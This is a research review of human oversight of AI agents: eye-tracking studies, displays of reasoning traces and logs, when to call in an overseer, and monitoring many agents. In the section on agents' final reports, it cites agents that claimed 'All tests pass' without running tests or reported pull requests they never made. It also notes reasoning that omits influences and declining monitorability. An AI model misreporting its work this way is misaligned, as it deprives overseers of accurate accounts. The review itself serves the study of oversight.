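The eye tracker worked for 19 physicians. They made 37% more fixations on the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, and almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations slightly more, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the sample was too small to rule out a real one. Physicians who looked at the advice more were not clearly more or less influenced by it. The physicians also did not spend more time looking at the explanations they rated as useful.

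*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) later reported the decisions of all 38 physicians in the experiment. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those they referred to a senior colleague. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. They didn't look back at the chart or the monitor any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

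The physicians thus caught most of the bad advice without any visible effort to investigate it. They had already examined the patient and settled on a dose, so they could compare the AI's dose with their own. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which made them easier to reject.

The results were much worse when the wrong advice was plausible. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors to decide whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each image came with an AI's answer, which was right for 18 images and wrong for six. Half the participants could open a card explaining which part of the image to check and what to look for, without giving the answer.

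| When the AI was wrong | No card available | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze switches between the AI's answer and the image | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time looking at the image | 4.3 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Wrong answers rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

Participants who saw the cards switched about 40% more but rejected wrong answers only five percentage points more often, and Han and colleagues don't count that gain as evidence that cards improved diagnosis. Participants in both groups looked back and forth more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that something often seemed off to them, but they still accepted the wrong answer nearly half the time. The question had only two possible answers, so flipping a coin would have led them to reject about half of the AI's mistakes.

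Some of those answers may not have been wrong, because the correct ones came from the labels in a public collection of X-rays, not from a new diagnosis. Han and colleagues also point out that people can switch frequently because they are checking, because they are uncertain, or because the screen is demanding.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that deciding first protected the intensive care physicians, but it is a reasonable guess. It also fits the programmers, who did well when they had worked out for themselves what correct code should do. An agent's user can't form a full opinion beforehand without doing the job, but they could write down that they expect about ten tuna appetizers before opening the list. A list of three would then look suspicious.

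### What an eye tracker can certify

Gaze data are most useful for showing that someone did not read something. If an overseer's eyes never came near the action log, we can be fairly sure they didn't read it, even if they later say they did. Gaze data can also show which of two layouts gets people to look at a panel sooner.

The equipment limits even these uses. The tracker in the shopping experiment had an error of half a degree to one degree. On a screen 60 centimeters away, that is five to ten millimeters, or about one or two lines of code. It can show whether a shopper looked at the cart, but not whether a programmer read line 40 or line 41, let alone whether they saw an extra equals sign. In the intensive care experiment, the researchers got usable gaze data from only half of the physicians.

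An eye tracker can't distinguish reading from staring, so it can't show that a person noticed an error. Suppose a company requires programmers to look at each file for ten seconds before approving an agent's changes. Programmers could honestly meet that requirement and still miss an error, just as 12 radiologists looked at the gorilla without noticing it. The tracking record would look like proof of oversight, which could make an approval harder to question later.

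Gaze data are much more informative when researchers also seed the agent's work with errors. Suppose an overseer catches eight of 20 seeded errors, and the eye tracker shows that they never looked at three of the 12 they missed. Displaying those three more prominently might help the overseer catch them, but it probably wouldn't help with the other nine, which the overseer looked at and still missed.

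## How much of the reasoning trace and action log should be shown, and in what form?

Nobody has found a way to display an agent's trace that clearly makes people better at catching its errors. The most direct evidence comes from three small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which tested the full step-by-step trace, three kinds of summary, and a combination of the two. A list of the task's requirements looked promising in the second study, but in the third, people missed just as many wrong answers with such a list as without it, and they were more confident about the ones they missed.

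### Every step on the screen

In the first study, twelve people used the standard Magentic-UI display to run three tasks at once, and they could correct the agent as it worked. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve comparisons of Seattle Aquarium ticket prices.

The aquarium task asked how much a family with children aged five and two would save with annual passes if they visited four times a year. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of the six people noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents have their own prices. Only two people noticed this, one after the agent prompted them about it and the other because they happened to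 be watching at the right moment.

An estimated price takes up one line of a long trace, but it changes the final figure. Eight of the twelve people looked mainly at the final result, or checked further only if something in it seemed wrong. A total based on a guessed price looks like any other total, so they had no reason to open the trace. Others saw a problem but didn't act on it. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

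### Three shorter versions

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation summary described the answer and how the agent had reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these summaries to judge finished answers and could still open the full trace.

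| Summary | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers recognized | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments. With so few judgments, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and from about 45% to 81% for the list of requirements. Each summary also had its own three tasks, so the list may have had easier ones, and people spent longer on the list.

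Their comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process was reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But a flowchart with the steps "find the prices" and "calculate the savings" looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

A reasonable process is weak evidence because most wrong runs have one too. Suppose that 70% of an agent's answers are right, and that the steps look reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing reasonable steps should then raise a reader's confidence in the answer from 70% to only 72%. A line saying that the agent estimated a price could be much more informative. If such a line appears in 5% of right runs and 50% of wrong ones, finding it should lower the reader's confidence to 19%. (All these figures are invented.)

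People also struggled when a summary included too little about the process. One said that the list of requirements left the context "very torn apart". Participants went back to the full trace eight times while using the list, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. They liked seeing the assumptions, and one praised the list for showing what the agent could not find. The full trace was the least popular display overall, but the eight people who ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put it first.

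### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The third study combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking an item scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. People had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

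| | Ordinary trace | Combined display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to spot a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The counts follow from the published percentages and averages. The detection rate was 54% with both displays, and the two extra correct judgments came from people rejecting fewer right answers.

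The change in confidence is more troubling. With the ordinary trace, people were much surer of the right answers they accepted than of the wrong ones, so doubt was a useful sign that an answer needed rechecking. With the combined display, they were about equally sure of both. The programmers who missed silent defects in their agents' code had the same problem.

With only 12 people, all of these results are uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report them as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. For accuracy, g was 0.18 (95% interval −0.52 to 0.94), so the new display could have made judgments moderately worse or much better. For the time taken to spot a wrong answer, g was −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12). People in this sample were faster with the new display, but the data are compatible with no real difference. For confidence in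 wrong answers that people accepted, g was 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88), and the interval only just excludes zero.

The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers placed them by hand but followed the agent's account, even where it was false. If an agent wrote that it had searched for Friday trains but had really searched for Thursday ones, the Friday requirement still got a tick. A reader could easily take the tick to mean that someone had checked. One participant complained that the display seemed "100% confident". But the study didn't include a version without ticks, and the list itself may have been reassuring, since another participant accepted a result because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

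The test may also have hidden a benefit. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which would have helped them equally with both displays. Few people would go to that trouble for an everyday task, so a good display might matter more there.

### Skipping the reasoning and keeping the log

Developers' own accounts suggest that they want more information kept than they have time to read. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 67% said they checked the reasoning trace, logs or the agent's path through a task. But 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of information, and 58% wanted lasting information or audit logs. (These two figures add up to 100% by coincidence. They come from separate questions, and the published totals don't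 show how many people gave both answers.)

A developer could sensibly leave most traces unread and still want all of them saved. Suppose the developer delegates 100 tasks a month, and each trace takes half an hour to read. Reading them all would take 50 hours. If three tasks go visibly wrong, reading only those traces would take an hour and a half, but the developer can do that only if the software saved them. One interviewee said the agent's reasoning disappeared once the final answer arrived.

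The reasoning and the log also serve different purposes. One interviewee said following the reasoning too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Another wanted a record of every command as an audit trail. A third imagined a map of the file system showing where the agent had been, and a user could read such a map in seconds.

A saved log doesn't help, though, when a task goes wrong without any visible sign, because nobody knows to open it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make the important parts, such as unexpected behavior and the resources an agent used, easier to find. Their figures are self-reports from volunteers, and people may overstate how carefully they read.

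### "All tests pass"

Many people read only the report an agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with the action logs of 5,851 real coding sessions, most of them in Claude Code. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, the claims referred to 9% of the actions.

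That figure mostly reflects how short the reports are, and a useful summary has to be short. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence like "I updated all the tests" counted as covering a single edit, and four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. Reports also covered nearly as small a share of the actions when developers kept the agent's code as when they later changed it, so low coverage isn't a warning sign.

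Some of the individual claims are more worrying, because a reader who believes them has no reason to open the log. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it reported creating a pull request (a proposed change for colleagues to review) but had only looked at the results of existing checks.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports follow the agent's plan instead of its work. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six broad kinds of action, such as reading, writing and executing, and calculated

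repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

R is the report, P is the plan, L is the log, and |R| is the number of items in the report. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of items that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but it reads, edits, reads again and edits again. Its report says it completed the three planned steps. All three match the plan but only two match the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. A positive number means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

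The median repair was zero, so reports didn't generally lean toward the plan. But repair rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. This is a problem for someone who approves a plan and later reads only the report, because the report is most likely to echo the plan when the agent has departed from it. The measure is crude because it treats an edit to the wrong file the same as an edit to the right one.

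Newer models may write more accurate reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 found that these models were less likely than previous ones to falsely claim they had completed a task.

### Does the reasoning explain the action?

Reading an agent's reasoning is a useful check only if the reasoning has some connection to what the agent does next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a test of this connection, which paired the prompt for one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. Across 396 of these mismatched pairs, the model gave the action that matched the substituted reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much of the reasoning it received. It gave the action it had originally taken for that prompt 13% to 17%.

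*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a similar effect in small models that had to move files, some of them locked. In one test, a file's status changed partway through. Without reasoning, the model Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 17 cases and the unlocked one in four. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in four cases and the unlocked one in 37. When given reasoning written for the opposite situation, it moved the locked file in 39 cases and the unlocked one in four.

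In these experiments, then, the reasoning strongly influenced the action, but it may still leave out other influences. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models of the time could follow a misleading hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

The logic in a trace can also be faulty. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. An overseer who read closely might catch such a mistake. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of school mathematics, warns that a trace can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid derivation of it. An overseer who found the invalid step might reject a correct answer.

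For many purposes, a reasoning trace doesn't have to be complete. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes faithfulness, which is how well the text reflects the model's whole computation, from monitorability, which is how well someone can use the text to identify a particular behavior. Suppose a trace omits most of what led an agent to a website but includes the words "I'll estimate the youth price". The trace is a poor account of the agent's thinking, but an overseer can easily use it to catch the guess.

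That usefulness may be declining. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than its predecessor's, and Anthropic found weak evidence that its September model may be harder to monitor. A summary of the reasoning could also easily omit the line about the estimate.

### Do people judge better with the reasoning in front of them?

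Even an accurate trace might persuade people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with 125 high school graduates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Each participant judged a model's answers to eight difficult science and math problems, half of which the model had got wrong. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the answers alone or with one of four additions, and paid them a bonus for each correct judgment.

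| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. Their figures support this only weakly. With the full trace, acceptance of right answers rose by 15 percentage points, but acceptance of wrong answers (second column, calculated from the accuracy rates they report) rose by only two. The results for the one-sided argument fit their conclusion somewhat better. Each percentage comes from about 96 judgments, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

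People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they were shown arguments for and against, but they still accepted nearly half. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, so an overseer who knows the subject could get more out of a trace.

Evidence from outside the model may help people check its answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways to help people check an AI's answers about documents. Passages from the source and explanations written by a model both made people faster without making them less accurate overall. But when the answer was a list or summary drawn from several places, people relied on the AI more if they had the model's explanation. *PaperTrail* (2026) linked each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to its evidence. People said they trusted the AI less with these links, but how much they relied on it didn't measurably change.

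### Who should write the summary?

A summary can come from the agent, from another model that reads the log, or from a program that counts entries in it. Suppose a coding agent edits four files, searches the test files and runs no tests. The three summaries might look like this:

| Source | Possible summary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | "Fixed the login bug. All tests pass." | It may include results that the agent never checked |
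| Another model | "Edited four files and reviewed the tests." | The model may misread the log or be too generous |
| A counting program | "Files changed: 4. Test runs: 0." | It doesn't show whether the changes are any good |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich provide some evidence on the second option. They had a small model from 2025 decide whether the action logs supported 99 claims from agents' reports, then checked the same claims by hand. The model found support for 67% of the claims, while the hand check found support for 36%. The model flagged only 26 (41%) of the 63 claims that failed the hand check. Its flags were usually correct, as 26 of the 33 claims it flagged also failed the hand check.

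The researchers chose these claims to cover each of the model's possible verdicts, so the percentages don't apply to reports in general. A current model would probably do better. But most of the errors favored the agent, which is the dangerous kind of error for a checker to make.

A counting program avoids this leniency because it applies the same rule to every run, and the agent can't make a zero sound better by rewording it. But someone has to decide what to count. If the agent runs the tests through an unusual script, the program may report no test runs, and if the agent deletes a failing test and runs the others, the program will still count a test run. The log entries also have to be trustworthy. In the coding sessions, the surrounding software recorded each command as the agent issued it. Magentic-UI's log instead contains descriptions that can be wrong, as in the pizza order.

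A program can count the websites an agent visited, but only the agent can report that it assumed a family lived outside Washington. It therefore makes sense to take facts about actions from the log and assumptions from the agent, and to label which is which. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest also marking any claimed result that has no matching check in the log. If no tests had run, for example, a note saying so would appear next to "All tests pass." None of these studies planted errors to see which kind of summary helps people catch the most.

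### What people read last

The order of items in a display matters as well as the items themselves. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a planted defect, and the researchers swapped their positions for about half the participants.

One defect wrongly denied a discount to customers at membership level 2. When the file containing it came first, 34 of 56 people found the defect (61%). When the file came last, 18 of 50 did (36%). The odds of finding it (the number who found it divided by the number who didn't) fell 64%, from 1.55 to 0.56. For the other defect, the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

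On average, the first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of the participants didn't think a defect's position had affected whether they found it, so people may not know they need to compensate.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a much larger study of real projects, analyzed 330,343 pull requests and found a weaker pattern. The share of files that developers later changed while fixing bugs rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth, but position explained almost none of the variation. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so later files may also differ in kind. The number of files was more clearly linked to reviewers' comments. Each additional file was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file would receive a comment, or about 60% lower odds for ten more files. Reviewers can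 read a file without commenting on it, so comments are only a rough sign of attention.

One remedy is to put the riskiest changes first, if software can identify them. Another is to have two reviewers read in opposite orders. At the rates for the discount defect, and assuming the reviewers work independently, at least one would find it 75% of the time wherever it was. If both read in the same order, at least one would find it 85% of the time in the first file but only 59% in the last.

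Rearranging an agent's trace creates a problem that rearranging files may not, because each step depends on earlier ones. A participant in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said that an early error was a sign that everything after it was unreliable, and that such errors were harder to find when the citation summary reversed the order of the steps. It may be better to keep a trace's steps in order and highlight the risky ones in place.

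## When during a run should the overseer be called in?

Developers who use coding agents seem to do most of their oversight before the agent starts and after it finishes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews held in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers, and sorts the developers' work into four moments.

| Moment | What developers did | What made it difficult |
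|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Listed things the agent must never delete; kept a file of standing instructions | They knew little about how the agent worked, and some just kept the default settings |
| Planning with the agent | Drafted a plan together; split the job into small parts; wrote the crucial lines of code themselves | They couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Watching the run | Glanced at the log; noticed when a run took unusually long | An agent that had gone wrong often didn't recover when corrected, so they started again |
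| Reviewing afterward | Read the diff; ran tests; asked another model to check | They hadn't written the code, and each fix meant reviewing it again |

The developers rarely watched their agents work, and most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave their agents small, quick tasks. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the findings could differ for other workplaces and longer tasks.

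The developers talked about review more than anything else and had found ways to shorten it. Besides trusting the plan and the tests, they skimmed the agent's summaries and explanations for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer, who had started using the programming language Go within the past month, shipped a feature in it after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when the answers agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

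Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to review. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, goes further and defends neglecting the live run on principle. It argues that constant monitoring defeats the autonomy that makes an agent useful, so supervision should move to specifying the task and inspecting the result.

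A plan to delete the old test records can be sensible even when the command that carries it out names the wrong folder. Zhu and Cai point out that someone approving a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error like this one, and that if the agent asks only after an irreversible action, the person is only being notified and can't control it.

### Fewer problems, but not much better correction

Planning can still prevent trouble. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person.

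Chen and colleagues separately measured how often the agent took a problematic action and how often people corrected one once it was visible. The choice of strategy affected the rate of problematic actions more reliably than the rate of correction. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's success at stepping in during the run didn't improve as much. No strategy received the best participant ratings on every measure.

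How often an agent does something problematic and how often users stop it need to be measured separately. In an invented example, an agent does something problematic in 40 of 100 runs, and its users stop half of these, so 20 get through. With a plan review, it does so in only 20 runs and users again stop half, so 10 get through. Users are no better at catching problems, but an employer who counted only the harm might conclude that they had become more careful.

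Participants' comments suggest that they stepped in partly based on whether a risky moment looked like it needed their judgment. A pause button doesn't help much if the overseer sees what looks like an ordinary form and has no sign that it needs their attention.

### A check partway through

A plan review comes too early to catch mistakes in carrying out the plan, and a final review may come after a mistake has spread. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the best times to check in between.

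In an initial study, researchers watched eight people use three existing agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually inspected the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check. But checking every step wasn't appealing either, and one person said, "I'd rather do it myself".

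The model estimates how long this routine will take. If the person has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + T*(m − 1)]

C is the time to check the result at step j, D is the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, F is the time to explain the fix, and R is the time for the agent to redo steps m to j. T*(x) is the shortest expected time to finish once everything up to step x is correct. The sum covers every step m where the first error could be. A program works backward from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest total expected time.

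One error in the first study was a travel agent whose log said it had clicked July 4 when the screen showed July 9. Suppose this happens at step 2 of ten, and the agent then looks for a hotel, a taxi and a restaurant on the wrong date. Checking a result takes 20 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3, and redoing a step takes 20. (These times are invented, and the time needed to explain the fix is left out because it is the same either way.)

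| | Check only at the end | Also check after step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error at step 2 | 226 seconds | 146 seconds |
| Error at step 9 | 107 seconds | 112 seconds |
| No error | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |

With one check at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, but the earlier check reduces that to four. If the wrong date were the only possible error, the extra check would save time on average as long as more than one run in five had that error.

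In the model, people who check a result judge it correctly. This is optimistic, because people often miss errors they look at. If the person noticed the wrong date only half the time at step 5, but always at the end, the extra check would be worthwhile only if more than two runs in five had the error.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the checks the model recommended, and the agent made an error at the same point both times. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the participants, 39 preferred the extra checks.

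The saving depends on the agent failing often. The schedules were based on success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, at which the agent would complete only about a third of the tasks without an error. At 99% per step, an agent would complete about 90% of ten-step tasks correctly, and the check after step 5 in the travel example would take more time than it saved.

Errors can waste more than time. If step 6 pays for a nonrefundable hotel room, a check just before it could be worthwhile even if errors are rare. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

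If users choose how often to check, they could put the checks in the wrong places. Participants expected simple tasks to need fewer checks, and many thought filling a shopping cart was trivial, but agents often failed at it.

### What interruptions reveal

Users can also decide for themselves when to step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how often Claude Code users did this in late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

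Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble. The news site The Decoder played down the increase, writing that they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the rate nearly doubled but rose by only four turns in 100.

An interruption shows that the user was paying some attention, though not necessarily to the agent's reasoning or actions. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was adding missing technical context or correcting something. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can often notice without reading the log. In another 7%, the user already had enough help.

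The increase could also occur without any change in attention. Users who see every prompt can object by refusing one, but those who approve automatically have to interrupt. If each turn had three prompts and users refused 3% of prompts, they would refuse at least one in about 9% of turns. Turning off the prompts could convert some of those refusals into interruptions. The rise in automatic approval could come from justified trust or from the approval fatigue that Anthropic has described elsewhere. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

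The figures don't measure errors in the other 91% of turns. To learn whether experienced users are better overseers, Anthropic would need to know how many turns contained an error and what share of those the users interrupted in time.

People were also less involved in more complex tasks. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex.

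### Letting software decide when to call

An agent can ask for help itself. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to seek approval. Stopping to ask is useful when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but an agent that is confident and wrong won't ask.

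Confidence can be a poor guide to which cases a person should see. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,886 questions on factual knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people without specialist training. In the main test, the model got 68.9% right and the people's majority vote got 49.9%.

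The researchers then used confidence to choose between the model's answer and the people's answer to each question, which raised accuracy to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing correctly every time would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The method achieved less than a twentieth of that gain because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

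Sending people the right questions would solve only part of the problem. On the questions where the model was least confident, people got 28.4% right by themselves and 38.3% right when they saw the model's two most likely answers. When the model was right, this help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance. People mostly adopted the model's correct answers, which doesn't require an overseer. Xu and colleagues therefore see the bottleneck as getting the right decisions to people and helping them catch the model's mistakes.

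The participants weren't experts, the model was a small one from 2025, and answering a question is different from overseeing a run. The experiment was also too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points reliably. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain and others, 2025) had earlier reported better results from a similar method on a single fact-checking task, so the method may work where the model's confidence better predicts whether it is right.

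An alarm can use an agent's behavior as well as its confidence. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor that combines signs such as the agent's effort, the content of its reasoning and changes on the screen into a running risk score. When the score got too high, the system called in a stronger model. It did so in 38 runs, and this rescued 23 of the 70 runs that would otherwise have failed. At least 32 of those 70 therefore never triggered a call. A person called in at the same points might rescue fewer, since they would first have to work out what had happened.

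The overseer could also be called in when the run departs from what the user agreed to. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users report, recommends organizing a run around the user's "mandate", or expectations for how the agent should do the task. The person would then oversee changes to the mandate instead of approving individual actions. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent could have stopped when it couldn't find the youth price and asked whether an estimate was acceptable. That question is easy to answer, and the user would have seen it before the guess was hidden in a total.

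But the agent or its monitor has to recognize that guessing a price is a change worth mentioning. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user.

### One person, several agents

Oversight gets harder when the overseer has other agents to look after. *ParallelPilot* (2026) studied 14 developers who regularly run several coding sessions at once. They had to coordinate the sessions as well as monitor them, and after an interruption they had to work out again what each one was doing.

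Even a short time spent rebuilding context greatly reduces the number of agents one person can handle. Suppose each agent works for ten minutes and then needs a one-minute check. The person is fully occupied with 11 agents. If it also takes a minute and a half to remember what each agent was supposed to do, five agents are enough to fill the person's time:

(10 + 2.5) / 2.5 = 5

Even five is optimistic because it leaves the overseer no spare time. When two agents finish together, one has to wait, and the easiest way for the overseer to clear the queue is to check less carefully.

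Better tools can reduce the attention this takes. In the ParallelPilot study, 16 developers worked on matched tasks with and without a tool built for this purpose. They reported that with the tool they were more aware of what was going on, recovered context more easily and felt comfortable supervising more sessions. But developers who feel comfortable with more sessions may still miss errors in them, and if the tool encourages people to add agents, the extra agents could use up the attention it saves.

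Putting several tasks into one session can also hurt the agent's performance. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding-agent setups that had to leave a task unfinished, work on others and come back. All seven completed fewer tasks and cost more than when they worked without interruption. A user who jumps between tasks in one session may therefore have to find more errors with less attention.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes supervising many agents as a problem of allocating attention, and calls for explicit rules about when an agent should stop and ask. Nobody yet knows where to set the threshold. Zhu and Cai note that existing systems can involve people at important decisions and anomalies, but don't establish how often to call someone who is supervising many agents.

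The best time to check a single agent may not be the best time for someone overseeing several. In the travel example, the check after step 5 saved 80 seconds when the date was wrong, but only because the agent spent less time redoing its work. The person's own effort rose from 46 seconds to 66. Someone waiting for a single agent would gladly spend the extra 20 seconds to finish sooner. Someone with five agents has other work to do while one of them repeats a few steps, so they might do better to keep their extra checks for payments, deletions and other actions that an agent can't fix by redoing them.

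## A trace display that follows from the evidence, and how to test it

Suppose five developers share 20 coding agents, and each agent takes 60 actions an hour. A median coding session is about 60 actions long, so each agent would finish roughly one task an hour. Together the agents would take 1,200 actions an hour, and a person who tried to read them all would have three seconds for each. The evidence is good enough to sketch a display for this team, although parts of the sketch are guesses and nobody has tested the whole.

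### How many actions can interrupt a person

The developers take turns answering the agents' interruptions. Control-room guidance considers fewer than one alarm every ten minutes very likely acceptable, which comes to about six an hour. The share of actions that can interrupt the person on duty is therefore at most

6 / 1,200 = 0.5%

Software has to allow or block the other 99.5% without asking anyone.

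The limit comes from industrial plants, and a question about a database may take longer to answer than an alarm about a full tank. Six interruptions an hour take up 12 minutes if each lasts two minutes, but 48 if each lasts eight, which leaves the person on duty little time for anything else. Dividing the interruptions among all five developers would raise the limit to 30 an hour, or 2.5% of actions, but then none of them could work undisturbed.

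Current software can just about stay within this budget. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewing model with the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage classifier would flag about six actions an hour, five of them harmless. These flags would use up the budget, so the agents' ordinary questions would have to wait in a list. The model would also miss a dangerous action roughly every five hours.

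### What goes where

| Part of the display | When developers see it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with requirements | Before the work starts | Tested on agents: fewer problematic actions, but not much better correction |
| Numbers the developer expects | Before the work starts | Guess, suggested by doctors who chose a dose before seeing the AI's |
| At most six interruptions an hour | Before an irreversible action | Limit borrowed from control rooms; the choice of actions is a guess |
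| Requirements, assumptions and things not found | Beside the result | Tested on agents: promising in one small study, no gain in detection in the next |
| Placing that list where developers accept the work | When they decide whether to merge it | Borrowed from hospitals |
| Link from each claim to the log | When they want to check a claim | Tested on agents as part of a larger display: perhaps faster, but no more errors caught |
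| Full log | After something goes wrong | Borrowed from accident investigation |

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete customer accounts that nobody has used for two years. The plan says to keep any account with an unpaid invoice. Before approving it, the developer writes down that about 400 accounts should be deleted.

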